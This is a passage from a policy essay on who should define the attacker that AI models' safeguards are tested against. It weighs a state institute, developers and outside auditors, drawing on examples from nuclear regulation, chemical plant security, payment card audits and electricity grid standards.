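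A state institute could use classified intelligence and define the same attacker for every company. OpenAI accepts that companies cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. A standing specification would also spare officials from improvising. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that government officials worried that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and raised this informally because there was no lasting system for evaluating models before release.

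But government bodies can be slow and understaffed. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that the law behind the chemical security program expired in 2023. At one point, the health department had only 60 investigators for rules that cover more than a million organisations. A state institute might also be secretive. The UK AI Security Institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. A specification that developers and the public can't read would repeat the NRC's problem.

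Outside auditors have less to lose than a developer if a model fails, and they can test it without waiting for a government to hire its own staff. The Defense Department now requires independent assessments for many of its contractors. Auditors are less suited to deciding which attacker a model should be tested against. If the law requires an audit but doesn't specify an attacker, one auditor might assume a teenager and another a team of chemists, and a developer could hire whichever auditor was easier to satisfy. Auditing tools also vary in quality. In the payment card industry, some of the scanners that check companies' networks missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received certificates.

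Dividing the work among a state institute, developers and auditors seems better than giving it all to one of them. The institute would assess the threat, set the policy limit and publish both with its reasons. Developers would comment only after the threat assessment was finished, and would then design their own safeguards. Auditors would run the tests. Smaller developers, which may lack the staff to turn a description of an attacker into a defence, could follow a list of required measures instead, as operators with less dangerous nuclear material can. The evidence for this arrangement is limited. Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to say which kind of regime produces the best security, and their study is mainly about protecting AI systems from theft and compromise.

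Developers could agree on a common definition of the attacker through an industry body and publish their results against it, without waiting for government action. American electricity companies similarly began with voluntary standards for grid reliability. Some did not fully comply, and the industry's own standards body asked for legal powers to enforce the rules, which Congress granted in 2005.
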